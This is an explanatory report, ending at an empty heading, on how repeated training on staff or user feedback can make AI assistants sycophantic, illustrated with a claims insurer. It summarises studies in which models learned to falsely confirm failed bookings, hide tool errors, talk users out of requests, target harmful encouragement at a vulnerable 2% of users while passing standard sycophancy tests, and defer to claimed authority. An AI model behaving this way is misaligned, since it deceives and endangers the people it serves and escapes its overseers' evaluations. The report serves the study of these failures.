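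The change is also larger when the model was originally about as likely to agree as to disagree. For a given difference in weight, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the original probability of agreeing, so a model that almost always corrects a particular mistake changes very little. An insurer should therefore expect the largest shifts on questions the assistant already answers inconsistently, such as those about unusual policy wording, rather than on plain arithmetic.

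### Where the reward gap comes from

The reward usually comes from comparisons. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A reward gap of 1 corresponds to raters preferring the first answer 73% of the time. A gap of zero is an even split.

Only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, show directly whether raters like agreement. Shapira and colleagues define the bias in these pairs as the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and there is enough data, this bias equals the mean reward gap. If the model fits them imperfectly, the bias still predicts the direction of the gap if it exceeds an allowance for the errors of fit.

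Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction, because the average is taken over log-odds. Suppose 90% of agreeing drafts are mildly wrong and beat the correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are outrageously wrong and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of correction. Staff who let small errors pass but reject large ones almost every time can therefore still train a model towards correction, at least when optimisation is weak.

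At the insurer, a single edit can create a mixed pair. If the assistant writes "this policy appears to cover slow leaks" and the handler replaces that with the refusal they had asked for, preference optimisation treats the refusal as the better answer. If the handler instead checks the policy, sees that the assistant is right and keeps the correction, no pair is created because nothing was edited. Training data made up only of edited pairs could therefore include the cases where handlers overruled good corrections and leave out those where they accepted them.

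Balancing the log by topic would not remove the bias. One handler may wrongly believe that a leak is excluded, while another wrongly believes that it is covered. If both prefer drafts that agree with them, their feedback cancels out on leaks but still trains the assistant to agree with whichever handler it is helping. Its overall refusal rate could look neutral even while it tells each handler what they already thought.

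### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They added a false belief to factual questions, either as a tentative suggestion ("I think the answer is X") or as a challenge to an earlier correct answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and scored them all.

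The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30–40% they gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with suggestions, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

They next checked whether the gap predicts behaviour, using *best-of-N* selection. A model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger selection, though the model's weights stay the same. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model, so this tested the prediction on new answers. They also found that a model agreed with false beliefs more often after reinforcement learning than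 before it.

The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing a model to support the user or to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may therefore have sounded warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have preferred that style rather than the agreement itself. The questions were also mostly about general knowledge, not disputed insurance claims, and nobody retrained a model repeatedly. The prompts didn't state the user's rank, so the results don't show whether a model defers more to a manager than to a stranger, which other experiments have tested.

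### When the person who asks also rates

Raters might favour agreement for two reasons. They may find a supportive answer kinder or more pleasant, even when they know that the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's mistake, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues point out that the second cause should be strongest under *author-coupled rating', in which the person who wrote the request also rates the answer. They conjecture, but did not test, that author-coupled rating produces more sycophantic models than rating by independent people.

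The conjecture matters here because author-coupled rating is the default in an office, where handlers edit the answers to their own requests. An invented example shows how large the effect may be. Suppose one handler in ten holds a mistaken belief about a policy. People who hold the belief choose the draft that agrees with it 80% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that draft 30% of the time. If the mistaken handlers rate the answers to their own requests, the agreeing draft wins 80% of comparisons. If randomly chosen colleagues rate those answers, it wins 35%. The assistant is therefore trained to repeat the mistake under the first arrangement and to correct it under the second, even though the staff and their opinions are the same.

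Having colleagues rate the drafts helps in this example only because few handlers hold the belief. If nine in ten held it, the agreeing draft would still win 75% of comparisons. A rater from outside the team might then be a better choice, if the insurer can find one who knows enough about the policies.

There are also reasons to doubt the conjecture. The author of a request has read the claim file and may recognise a good correction that a colleague would miss. A handler who must answer for a wrongful refusal has reason to welcome a warning. How these effects balance in a real workplace is unknown, but an insurer could find out fairly cheaply by having both the author and a colleague rate the same drafts.

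A team leader's approval is harder to classify. The leader formally counts as an independent rater because the handler wrote the request. But if the handler was following the leader's instruction to refuse more leak claims, the leader is in effect rating an answer to their own request, which reflects their own belief.

What the assistant learns from this depends on what the request contains. If handlers mention the leader's view, or the log identifies the leader, the assistant can learn to agree with whichever view it finds there. If neither appears, it can only learn the leader's usual preferences as a fixed leaning, for example towards refusal. The two look alike until a leader with different opinions takes over. An assistant that has learned to agree would then change its advice at once, while one with a fixed leaning would give the same advice until retraining changed it.

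### Pressure that a whole team shares

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that sustained strain changes which answers raters prefer, and that colleagues in the same conditions shift together. They include a plan for testing this. Their evidence about strain comes mainly from content moderators, who look at disturbing material all day, and they expect strained raters to favour emotionally validating replies. A claims team with a backlog is under a different kind of pressure. It might well favour drafts that do what the request says, since a draft that questions the request takes time to deal with.

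This arithmetic applies to any pressure that raters share. If raters make 20% of their judgements under pressure, and the pressure makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for that kind of answer rises by 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. Collecting more feedback under the same conditions measures this shift more precisely but does not remove it.

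Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it seems. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 unconnected raters. The correlation among real raters is unknown, so the example shows only how quickly the benefit of having many raters can disappear.

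### How the effect builds up over repeated rounds

A modest bias can grow large if each round of training starts from the previous round's model. Suppose the assistant agrees with handlers' false beliefs 30% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and η = 0.5. For simplicity, all agreeing answers get the same reward, and so do all correcting ones. Each round then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The odds start at 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and rise to 0.71 after one round, so the assistant then agrees 41% of the time.

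| Completed rounds | Gap 1, starting from the last model | Gap 1, starting from the original model | Gap −1, starting from the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 41% | 14% |
| 3 | 66% | 41% | 9% |
| 4 | 76% | 41% | 5% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% | 3% |

If every round starts from the original model and uses it as the reference, agreement stays at 41% however often the insurer retrains, because the bias affects it only once. So the choice of reference model matters as much for agreement as it did for the shrinking appeals paragraph.

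The last column shows the opposite case, in which handlers prefer correction as strongly as they preferred agreement before. With the same settings, the same algorithm almost eliminates sycophancy in five rounds. The mathematics does not make staff feedback inherently flattering. An office where people get into trouble for wrongful refusals and thank colleagues who catch their mistakes might train a more candid assistant every month. Shapira and colleagues show that if the gap does favour agreement, a suitable penalty on agreement can prevent the increase in sycophancy, provided that software can detect agreement reliably.

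All of these figures hold only if the gap stays constant, which it probably would not. As the assistant becomes more agreeable, complaints and lost appeals might make handlers more careful, which would shrink or reverse the gap. Handlers might instead get used to an assistant that never argues and start to find corrections irritating, which would widen the gap.

Informative comparisons would also become rarer. When the assistant agrees 30% of the time, 42% of randomly drawn pairs of drafts contain one that agrees and one that corrects. At 84% agreement, only 27% do. An office that shows its handlers a single draft is worse off, because at 84% agreement a handler with a mistaken belief will see a correction in only about one request in six, and so will have few chances to reward one.

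## Experiments that repeat the feedback loop on language models

The figures for rising agreement come from a formula rather than a trained model. Two studies ran the loop on actual language models for many rounds, with software giving the feedback in place of people.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 chat model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They retrained the model on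 these examples, then repeated the process with the retrained model until the ratings stopped rising.

Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not a pair of answers to compare. This suits a company whose users occasionally click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

They ran the loop in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | Average rating before training | Average rating after training |
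|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking heroin to get through a stressful evening | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | Good news about a booking that had in fact failed | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice | Conversations in which they tried something risky and enjoyed it | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | Agreement with the opinion implied by their question | 6.8 | 9.6 |

The booking setting is the closest to office work. The model had a booking tool that always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned not to. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through. In one conversation, a couple wanted a restaurant table for their anniversary, and the model confirmed one for 7.30 on 13 September, although the restaurant's system was down and the error message included an explicit instruction not to give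 false information. At other times the model asked for more details as if there had been no error, or tried to talk the user out of booking.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, although the original model had behaved well except for giving some risky advice. The researchers found the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

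The harm also spread to tasks the model was not trained on. A model trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings, and its average rating on that task was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. Training on politics did not have this effect. An insurer that trained its assistant on refusal letters would have reason to check the assistant's other work too, but could not predict from this experiment which tasks would change.

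Williams and colleagues deliberately chose unfavourable settings. Unlike in real use, the booking tool failed every time and risky decisions always turned out well. The aim was to show that such behaviour can arise from ordinary feedback, not to estimate how often it does.

### Harm aimed at one user in fifty

In a further therapy experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the other 98% preferred sound advice. The model could see notes about each user, which described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

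The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved normally with everyone else. In one comparison, a restaurant owner called Mateo described shouting at his staff and his wife. The model helped him explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as willing to do so, but told him to yell more often when they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible.

Average ratings rose from 4.3 to 6.5 in the vulnerable group and from 6.8 to 7.1 among the others. A company that tracked only user satisfaction would have seen an improvement in both groups.

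When half of the users rewarded harm, the model also learned to identify them by their favourite colour, a cue unrelated to vulnerability. When the two groups' opening messages were identical or hard to tell apart, the model could still distinguish the groups by their later replies, though less accurately. In these cases, it gave harmful answers to about 75% of the users who rewarded them and 20% of those who did not.

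In a blog post of the same title, the researchers suggest that the number of such users may matter more than their share. If so, having mostly careful staff would not protect a large organisation. Two per cent of a thousand claims handlers is twenty people, and at forty letters a day each, they would add about 16,000 letters to the log in a month.

Williams and colleagues expect this kind of targeting to be harder with paid annotators, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. An office is more like the therapy chatbot in this respect, because a handler's request may reveal who wrote it.

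### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Lower scores are better in this selection of their results:

| Model | Sycophancy on quiz questions | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Trained on bookings | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Trained on therapy, all users rewarding harm | 0.21 | 0.18 |
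| Trained on therapy, 2% of users rewarding harm | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Trained on therapy, all users rewarding harm, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The model that had learned to lie about bookings got the same scores as the original. The model that targeted 2% of its users did slightly better than the original, probably because the test questions did not contain the cues that set off its harmful behaviour. Tests built from the organisation's own requests would be more likely to contain those cues.

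The last row is the most worrying because it suggests that adding safety data could make an organisation more confident without making its assistant much safer. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into every round, hoping to keep the model from exploring harmful answers. This barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up most of the training data, but the model scored much better on tests.

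Asking the model to reason before answering did not help much either. In one case, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, but the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. Its training had never included written reasoning, yet its reasoning almost always justified whatever users had rewarded. It only occasionally acknowledged exploiting a user's weakness.

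### Why filtering the training data was not enough

A more direct remedy is to remove harmful conversations before training on them. Williams and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation, and they tried several versions of this filter. One used a written set of principles, another used a five-point harm scale, and a third used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and they failed in two ways.

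In the booking setting, the filter caught false confirmations, so the model stopped making them and learned to talk users out of booking instead. In one example, the ticket system was down when a user asked for *Swan Lake* tickets but worried that the ballet might be dull. The model agreed that it was slow and suggested looking at others. The filter let such answers through, although its instructions said that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Users would also find it harder to notice being talked out of a booking than a missing reservation.

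In the therapy setting, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations and eventually rejected almost all of them, but the model still learned to give extreme advice. The researchers think it extrapolated from mild cases. Among the answers that passed the filter, users preferred the slightly more encouraging ones, and training pushed the model further in that direction. An insurer might have the same problem if it deleted every letter without an appeals section, because handlers could still prefer the remaining letters that covered appeals in one sentence to those that used four.

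These results do not rule out filtering in general, because the filter was a 2024 model and a better one might detect subtle discouragement. But better detection would not solve the extrapolation problem, because in the therapy setting the filter had already removed most of what it was supposed to catch.

### Do other models behave the same way?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) came closest to a replication in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, and their results were more mixed. They adapted three of the four settings and trained eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much more harm each model did to the half of their simulated users who rewarded harmful answers than to the other half.

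In therapy conversations, larger models did less targeted harm, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm (−1 would mean that every larger model did less harm than every smaller one). In the advice and politics settings, larger models did more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. The role the researchers gave the model explained part of this difference. When they told the model in the advice setting that it was a therapist, the link between size and greater harm disappeared. Larger models seemed to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they were also better at detecting from the way a message was written that the user wanted approval.

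Safety training protected against targeted harm in the therapy setting, where two medium-sized models without it did about as much targeted harm as the smallest chat models. But a model's behaviour before retraining didn't predict how well this protection would last, since several models that started with no targeted harm did very different amounts after retraining. A sycophancy test predicted the outcome well in the advice setting but poorly in therapy.

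The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several answers to the same request, so a model could learn a harmful answer only if it already produced such answers fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the highest- and lowest-rated examples from a large pool of different conversations, which could include a rare harmful answer that a user happened to love. An office that trains only on letters that staff praised or complained about would be closer to Williams and colleagues' method.

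A simpler experiment found a smaller effect. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained a model once on conversations with simulated users, then measured how often it deceived people in a separate test. The rate was 26.9% before retraining. It rose to 27.9% when none of the users were biased towards harmful answers, 30.5% when 10% were, and 28.8% when 20% were, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. The increase was clearer when all the users were biased, with a rate of 36.5%.

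### A model that learns every night

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran the loop for much longer on much smaller models. Each of 127 simulated "lives" began with a copy of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. The model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a judge decided which attempts should become lessons. Each night, Kongsilp trained a low-rank adapter on that day's lessons and some from recent days, and the updated model attempted the next day's tasks.

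In most lives the job was to buy products that matched a request in a simulated online shop. Kongsilp tested each model regularly on 50 tasks outside its training data and scored its purchases from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared four judges with no training at all, using five lives for each:

| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
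| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

When the true outcome was used to judge the models' work, scores rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. The models that judged their own work improved almost as quickly at first, reaching 55 on day 7, but lost about half of that in the following week. Giving them the user's reaction did not prevent the decline. Kongsilp ran that version for a year in five further lives. Their scores peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5 on average, with three of the five at zero. A single life judged by the true outcome ended at 61. Three adapter designs meant to protect earlier learning did not stop the decline either.

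Between 17% and 47% of the lessons that the self-judging models trained on were their own failures. Training on these failures is a plausible but unproven cause of the decline, since the share of failures only weakly separated good results from bad among the self-judging lives. The self-judging models also differed from the comparison group in that they could retry failed tasks and train on pairs of better and worse attempts.

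### When polite thanks became a lesson

The fifth judge was a separate small model that was given the user's reaction but not the result. Kongsilp trained it on other conversations and kept it frozen, so the shopping model could not influence it. Its first version worked fairly well with users who said plainly whether the purchase was right.

Real people are often less direct, so in the next experiment some simulated users who had received nothing thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. A second version of the judge classified several of these farewells as praise. In three of the five lives, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 by the next day and did not recover. In the other two, the score reached 55 and 57.

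Kongsilp then built a third version, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of the five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth, which had trained on a single farewell on its first night, scored zero.

The outcomes of these lives depended heavily on the first night, when the model had at most six lessons to learn from. Across all three versions, seven of the twenty lives trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it never received a lesson. An insurer's log would contain thousands of letters, so one mistaken approval would have far less effect. The office equivalent would be many people making the same mistake, such as approving letters they have not read.

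Kongsilp also pooled 97 two-week shopping lives and found a rank correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures among each life's lessons and its final score. This overstates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures, which then become its lessons. The correlation is −0.61 without the lives judged by the true outcome. The first-night comparison is better evidence, because every life started at about the same level.

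### When good lessons were not enough

Keeping failures out of the lessons did not guarantee lasting improvement. Kongsilp continued the lives with the third judge to day 60. The four that had done well scored between 36 and 44 by day 30, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, about the same as the self-judging models. Only 2–10% of their lessons were failures, but the judge was so strict that it accepted about two lessons a day, compared with about twenty when the true outcome was used.

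A shortage of lessons is an obvious possible explanation, but some models in an earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with fewer. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test this. An organisation that trains only on carefully verified letters might also have to choose between clean data and enough data, though its larger models may not lose their gains in the same way.

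Correct lessons could also narrow a model's abilities. In a second set of tasks, the model served airline and retail customers. When the true outcome was the judge, every lesson was a real success, but about three quarters came from airline tasks because those were easier for the small models. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks. Its rate on retail tasks fell from 11% to 6%, a change within the noise, and its rate on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Similarly, a claims assistant that is already good at simple refusals would fill its own training log with them and add few difficult cases.

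### Feedback from people who cannot see the outcome

Airline customers in the customer-service tasks also could not see whether the agent had changed the booking in the database, whereas shopping users could see what the model had bought. In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and said that everything was perfect, although the agent had failed to cancel them.

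The judge had read the customer's reaction correctly, but the customer was wrong. Overall, 80% of the conversations the judge accepted as lessons were failures. The larger model's success rate across all tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. It fell to 13% when lessons were chosen by the true outcome instead, but with three lives in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The contrast was clearer on airline tasks, where models that learned from the true outcome ended with a 35% success rate and those that learned from customers' reactions ended with 2%.

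Before any training, the judge rated customers as satisfied after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. Kongsilp notes that the right answer in some airline tasks was to refuse the request. Customers may have been less grateful for a correct refusal than for a request wrongly granted, which would matter to anyone training a model on reactions to refusal letters.

The problem in both studies was therefore that people reward what they can see. The booking users could not see the error message, and the airline customers could not see the database. Interpreting their reactions more accurately would not have helped, because the reactions did not contain the missing information.

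If raters cannot tell whether a letter cites the right clause, the stable signal for correctness is zero (s = 0). With ρ = 0.8 and no penalty, any preference for the right clause that the supplier trained into the assistant then halves in about three rounds. The booking case was worse because users gave lower ratings when the model was honest about the error. This made s negative for honesty, and training pushed the model towards concealment.

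At the insurer, a handler can see the claim file and the draft but can't tell whether the refusal would be upheld on appeal. A team leader who approves the letter without opening the file sees even less, so the approval reflects how well the letter reads and whether the conclusion seems right. Adding a senior reviewer improves the feedback only if that person can check something the handler could not.

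### Lost skills and changed priorities

The two studies measured different kinds of change. Kongsilp measured competence, which in the shop mostly meant finishing a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of training judged by the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The collapsed models had largely stopped buying. This shows how quickly failed attempts can spoil a training log, but it gives little evidence of what a model endorses or prioritises.

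Williams and colleagues provide evidence of value drift in the sense used here. The model that targeted 2% of its users could still give sound advice, and did so to the other 98%. Retraining had changed when it put a user's welfare ahead of their approval.

The difference also affects how soon an organisation would notice a problem. Staff would quickly report an assistant that stopped finishing letters. But the models that learned to mislead people earned higher ratings as they got worse, so an organisation relying on the usual measures of satisfaction would have mistaken the change for progress.

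Neither study involved employees, managers or a large current model. The effect could be weaker with handlers than with simulated users, because handlers know the work and may be held responsible for a false statement. An invented booking would also be discovered when the guest arrived, but that would correct the assistant only if someone added the discovery to the training log and linked it to the original conversation. The effect could be stronger if handlers reward drafts that please their managers.

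Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues point to a user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Kongsilp cites more encouraging work in which chatbots improved by learning from users' reactions, including *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2025), where the learning took place over several rounds. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses real conversations and describes users' feedback as a noisy training signal, but does not follow a model through many rounds. Companies such as Cursor already retrain models on users' live reactions, but without the controlled comparisons that would link a change in behaviour to the feedback.

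## Experiments on which values move and whom models defer to

When a model is retrained repeatedly, the feedback, the training method and its starting point all affect the result at once. Experiments with a single round of training can vary one of these factors at a time. Other experiments involve no training and show whom a model already tends to believe.

### Following a model's opinions through training

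In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the opinions models express change during training. They collected 550 questions that call for a judgement rather than a fact, such as whether to stop immigration, with 50 on each of 11 topics. They saved copies of the model at regular intervals and had each copy answer every question five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic.

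Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the share of the training steps it takes for that probability to come close to its highest or lowest level. A drift time of 0.1 means that almost all the movement happened in the first tenth of training.

The experiments began with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which had only learned to predict text. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on either WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a public set of machine-written instructions and answers. After training on WildChat, the smallest model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of 0.09. When the same model trained on Alpaca, its share of neutral answers hardly changed and its share of supportive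 answers rose by 15 points.

People usually train on these datasets to make a model follow instructions, not to give it opinions. Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat produced neutral models because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. An insurer that trains a model on its handlers' finished letters could similarly give it a stance from the assistant that drafted them.

The second stage was preference training on two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Bhatia and colleagues report little or no drift at this stage, which slightly understates what they found. In the small model trained on WildChat, support on climate change rose by 1 to 27 points, depending on the algorithm. But most changes at this stage were smaller than those from supervised fine-tuning.

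The data explain much of the difference. In these datasets, the better and worse answers often differ in style but express the same opinion, so the comparison teaches the model little about opinions. To test this explanation, the researchers generated pairs for 9,453 prompts in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They then trained the small model to prefer the supportive answers:

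| Preference method | How it works | Change in support for immigration (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Trains against a reward model, with a penalty for leaving the reference model | 0 |
| SimPO | Learns directly from pairs, without a reference model | +15 |
| DPO | Learns directly from pairs, measured against a reference model | +53 |

When the researchers instead preferred answers that opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards that view, because the model had rarely expressed it before. PPO allowed more drift when the researchers weakened its penalty.

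The finding that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the change in values therefore applies to common public datasets, not to every kind of preference data. The order of the stages may also have contributed to this result. Supervised fine-tuning came first, on models that nobody had yet trained to behave in a particular way, whereas an insurer would start with a finished assistant.

### Side effects of training on maths and code

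Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, took four finished assistant models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained them further on maths problems or programming tasks, and then tested 15 aspects of their behaviour. The training material had nothing to do with values, so any change in the models' values was a side effect.

They compared supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with reinforcement learning in which a program scores the model's solutions by checking the answer or running the code.

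| Result across 60 combinations of model and test | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Equivalent to the original model, within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Too uncertain to classify | 10 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning had its largest effects on safety, factual accuracy and what the researchers call controllability, which includes accepting correction or shutdown and not seeking power. Twenty-eight results improved and 30 got worse, so an insurer that tracked only an average safety score could miss the changes. The controllability tests were two-choice questions, which measure which answer a model endorses and may not predict how it acts.

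The timing also varied. One model's instruction-following score had fallen 7 points by the first checkpoint and 12 by the end. Sycophancy sometimes got worse early in training and then partly recovered. But the model's internal representations kept moving away from the original even when its behaviour recovered, so a model that passes its monthly tests may still start the next round of retraining with different internal representations.

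The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training method. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate two to four times that of reinforcement learning and more than twice as many update steps. Elcock and colleagues also ran each setting only once. The smaller drift from reinforcement learning depended on rewards that a program could verify. A team leader's score for a refusal letter is an opinion, so the 1.53 points are weak evidence about training on ratings.

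### How much a reference-model penalty helped

Elcock and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning with a reference-model penalty, using the original model as the reference. They tested three strengths on two of the models and counted changes across 112 more detailed results:

| Penalty strength | Average size of change, in percentage points | Results shifted, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
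| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the average drift, while the weakest made little difference. An organisation that knows only that its supplier uses a reference model therefore knows very little about how much protection it gets. These penalty strengths are on a different scale from those in the earlier examples, so an insurer could not copy a strength of 0.50 and expect the same result.

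The penalty pulls the model back towards its original behaviour whether a change was good or bad, so it also reduced some improvements. The experiment covered only one round with a frozen reference, so it did not test replacing the reference each month, which lets drift compound.

### Training on corrected texts or on ratings

These results suggest that training on corrected letters carries different risks from training on ratings. Supervised fine-tuning on a finished letter trains the model even on sentences the handler never considered, whereas preference training on the draft and the edited version mainly teaches it what the handler changed.

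If handlers mostly correct spelling and tone, the original and edited versions express nearly the same values, so preference training should cause little value drift. If they regularly remove information about appeals, the pairs are more like the synthetic data that moved opinions by 53 points. An insurer could find out which is happening by reading a few hundred edits before choosing a method.

In *Value Drifts*, training on ratings through a reward model, with a penalty, moved opinions least, but that experiment covered only a single round. Williams and colleagues trained repeatedly on ratings from simulated users and saw large changes within a few rounds, because those users consistently rewarded one kind of answer.

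In *Value Drifts*, opinions usually changed quickly and then levelled off, so repeated training on a fixed archive of letters might add little drift after the first round. But the insurer's letters change with the assistant that drafts them, and neither study tested training data that change along with the model.

### Trusting a source and agreeing with a user

Whether staff feedback teaches an assistant to side with managers depends partly on how much it already defers to authority. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions and selected those that each model answered correctly. They then added a note that, according to "the verified source", a particular wrong answer was right. In every model except Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, 45–88% of the correct answers changed to the wrong one.

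In most models, a wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" than when it came from a source described as verified. Part of this gap may come from the wording, because "verified" sounds more certain. When only the description of the source varied, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a verified source the most.

They also examined whether deference to sources and agreement with users depend on the same internal process. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The average difference between activations with and without a source's note gives a direction associated with the source, and the same calculation gives one for the user. The researchers removed one direction at a time and measured how much less often the model followed the wrong answer:

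| Model | Direction removed | Change after a source's note (percentage points) | Change after a user's claim (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

In the first two models, removing either direction mainly affected the corresponding kind of deference. The separation was weaker in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. A fourth model's results were too mixed to interpret. In the three models in the table, shifting the internal signal from "source" towards "user" while leaving the text unchanged removed 55–61% of the difference in how readily the models accepted the two kinds of claim.

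The distinction matters in an office because a handler's opinion usually arrives as a user message, while a manager's may arrive as a memo or a note in the claim file. An assistant that has learned to correct handlers could still accept the same mistake from a memo. Kumar and Chopra found that removing the source direction also reduced wrong answers, by about 20–31 points, when the false claim appeared in a system message or a block formatted as a retrieved document.

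### Does deference rise with expertise?

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tested deference to authority with questions from medical licensing exams. After each question, they added a sentence saying that someone thought a wrong answer was correct. They varied only whether that person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

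Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters became less accurate as the person giving the hint became more senior. A first-year student's hint had almost no effect, while a physician's hint reduced accuracy from roughly 60% without a hint to 15%, 29% and 34%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. In one case, a model worked out that a patient's bicarbonate would be low, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high.

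Some of this deference is reasonable, since a physician is more likely to be right about medicine than a first-year student. Seniority at an insurer is weaker evidence of being right, because a claims director may know less about a particular leak than the handler who has read the file. The medical experiment does not show whether a model would treat the two kinds of seniority alike.

Other experiments found that credentials matter less. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) varied the expertise that users claimed, from novice upwards, and found that this made almost no difference. Joswin and colleagues point out that the study placed the claim before the question, whereas they placed it afterwards. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) found that five models followed a false claim more often when it came after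 the question, by up to 10 percentage points. But this general effect of position does not explain why expertise would matter in one position and not in the other.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how much each word in the prompt contributed to the answer. When a model deferred to the expert, the assertion that an answer was correct contributed more than the expert's credentials. If the same holds at work, a handler who confidently makes a mistaken claim could influence the assistant more than a manager who makes the same claim tentatively.

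### Tests of rank at work

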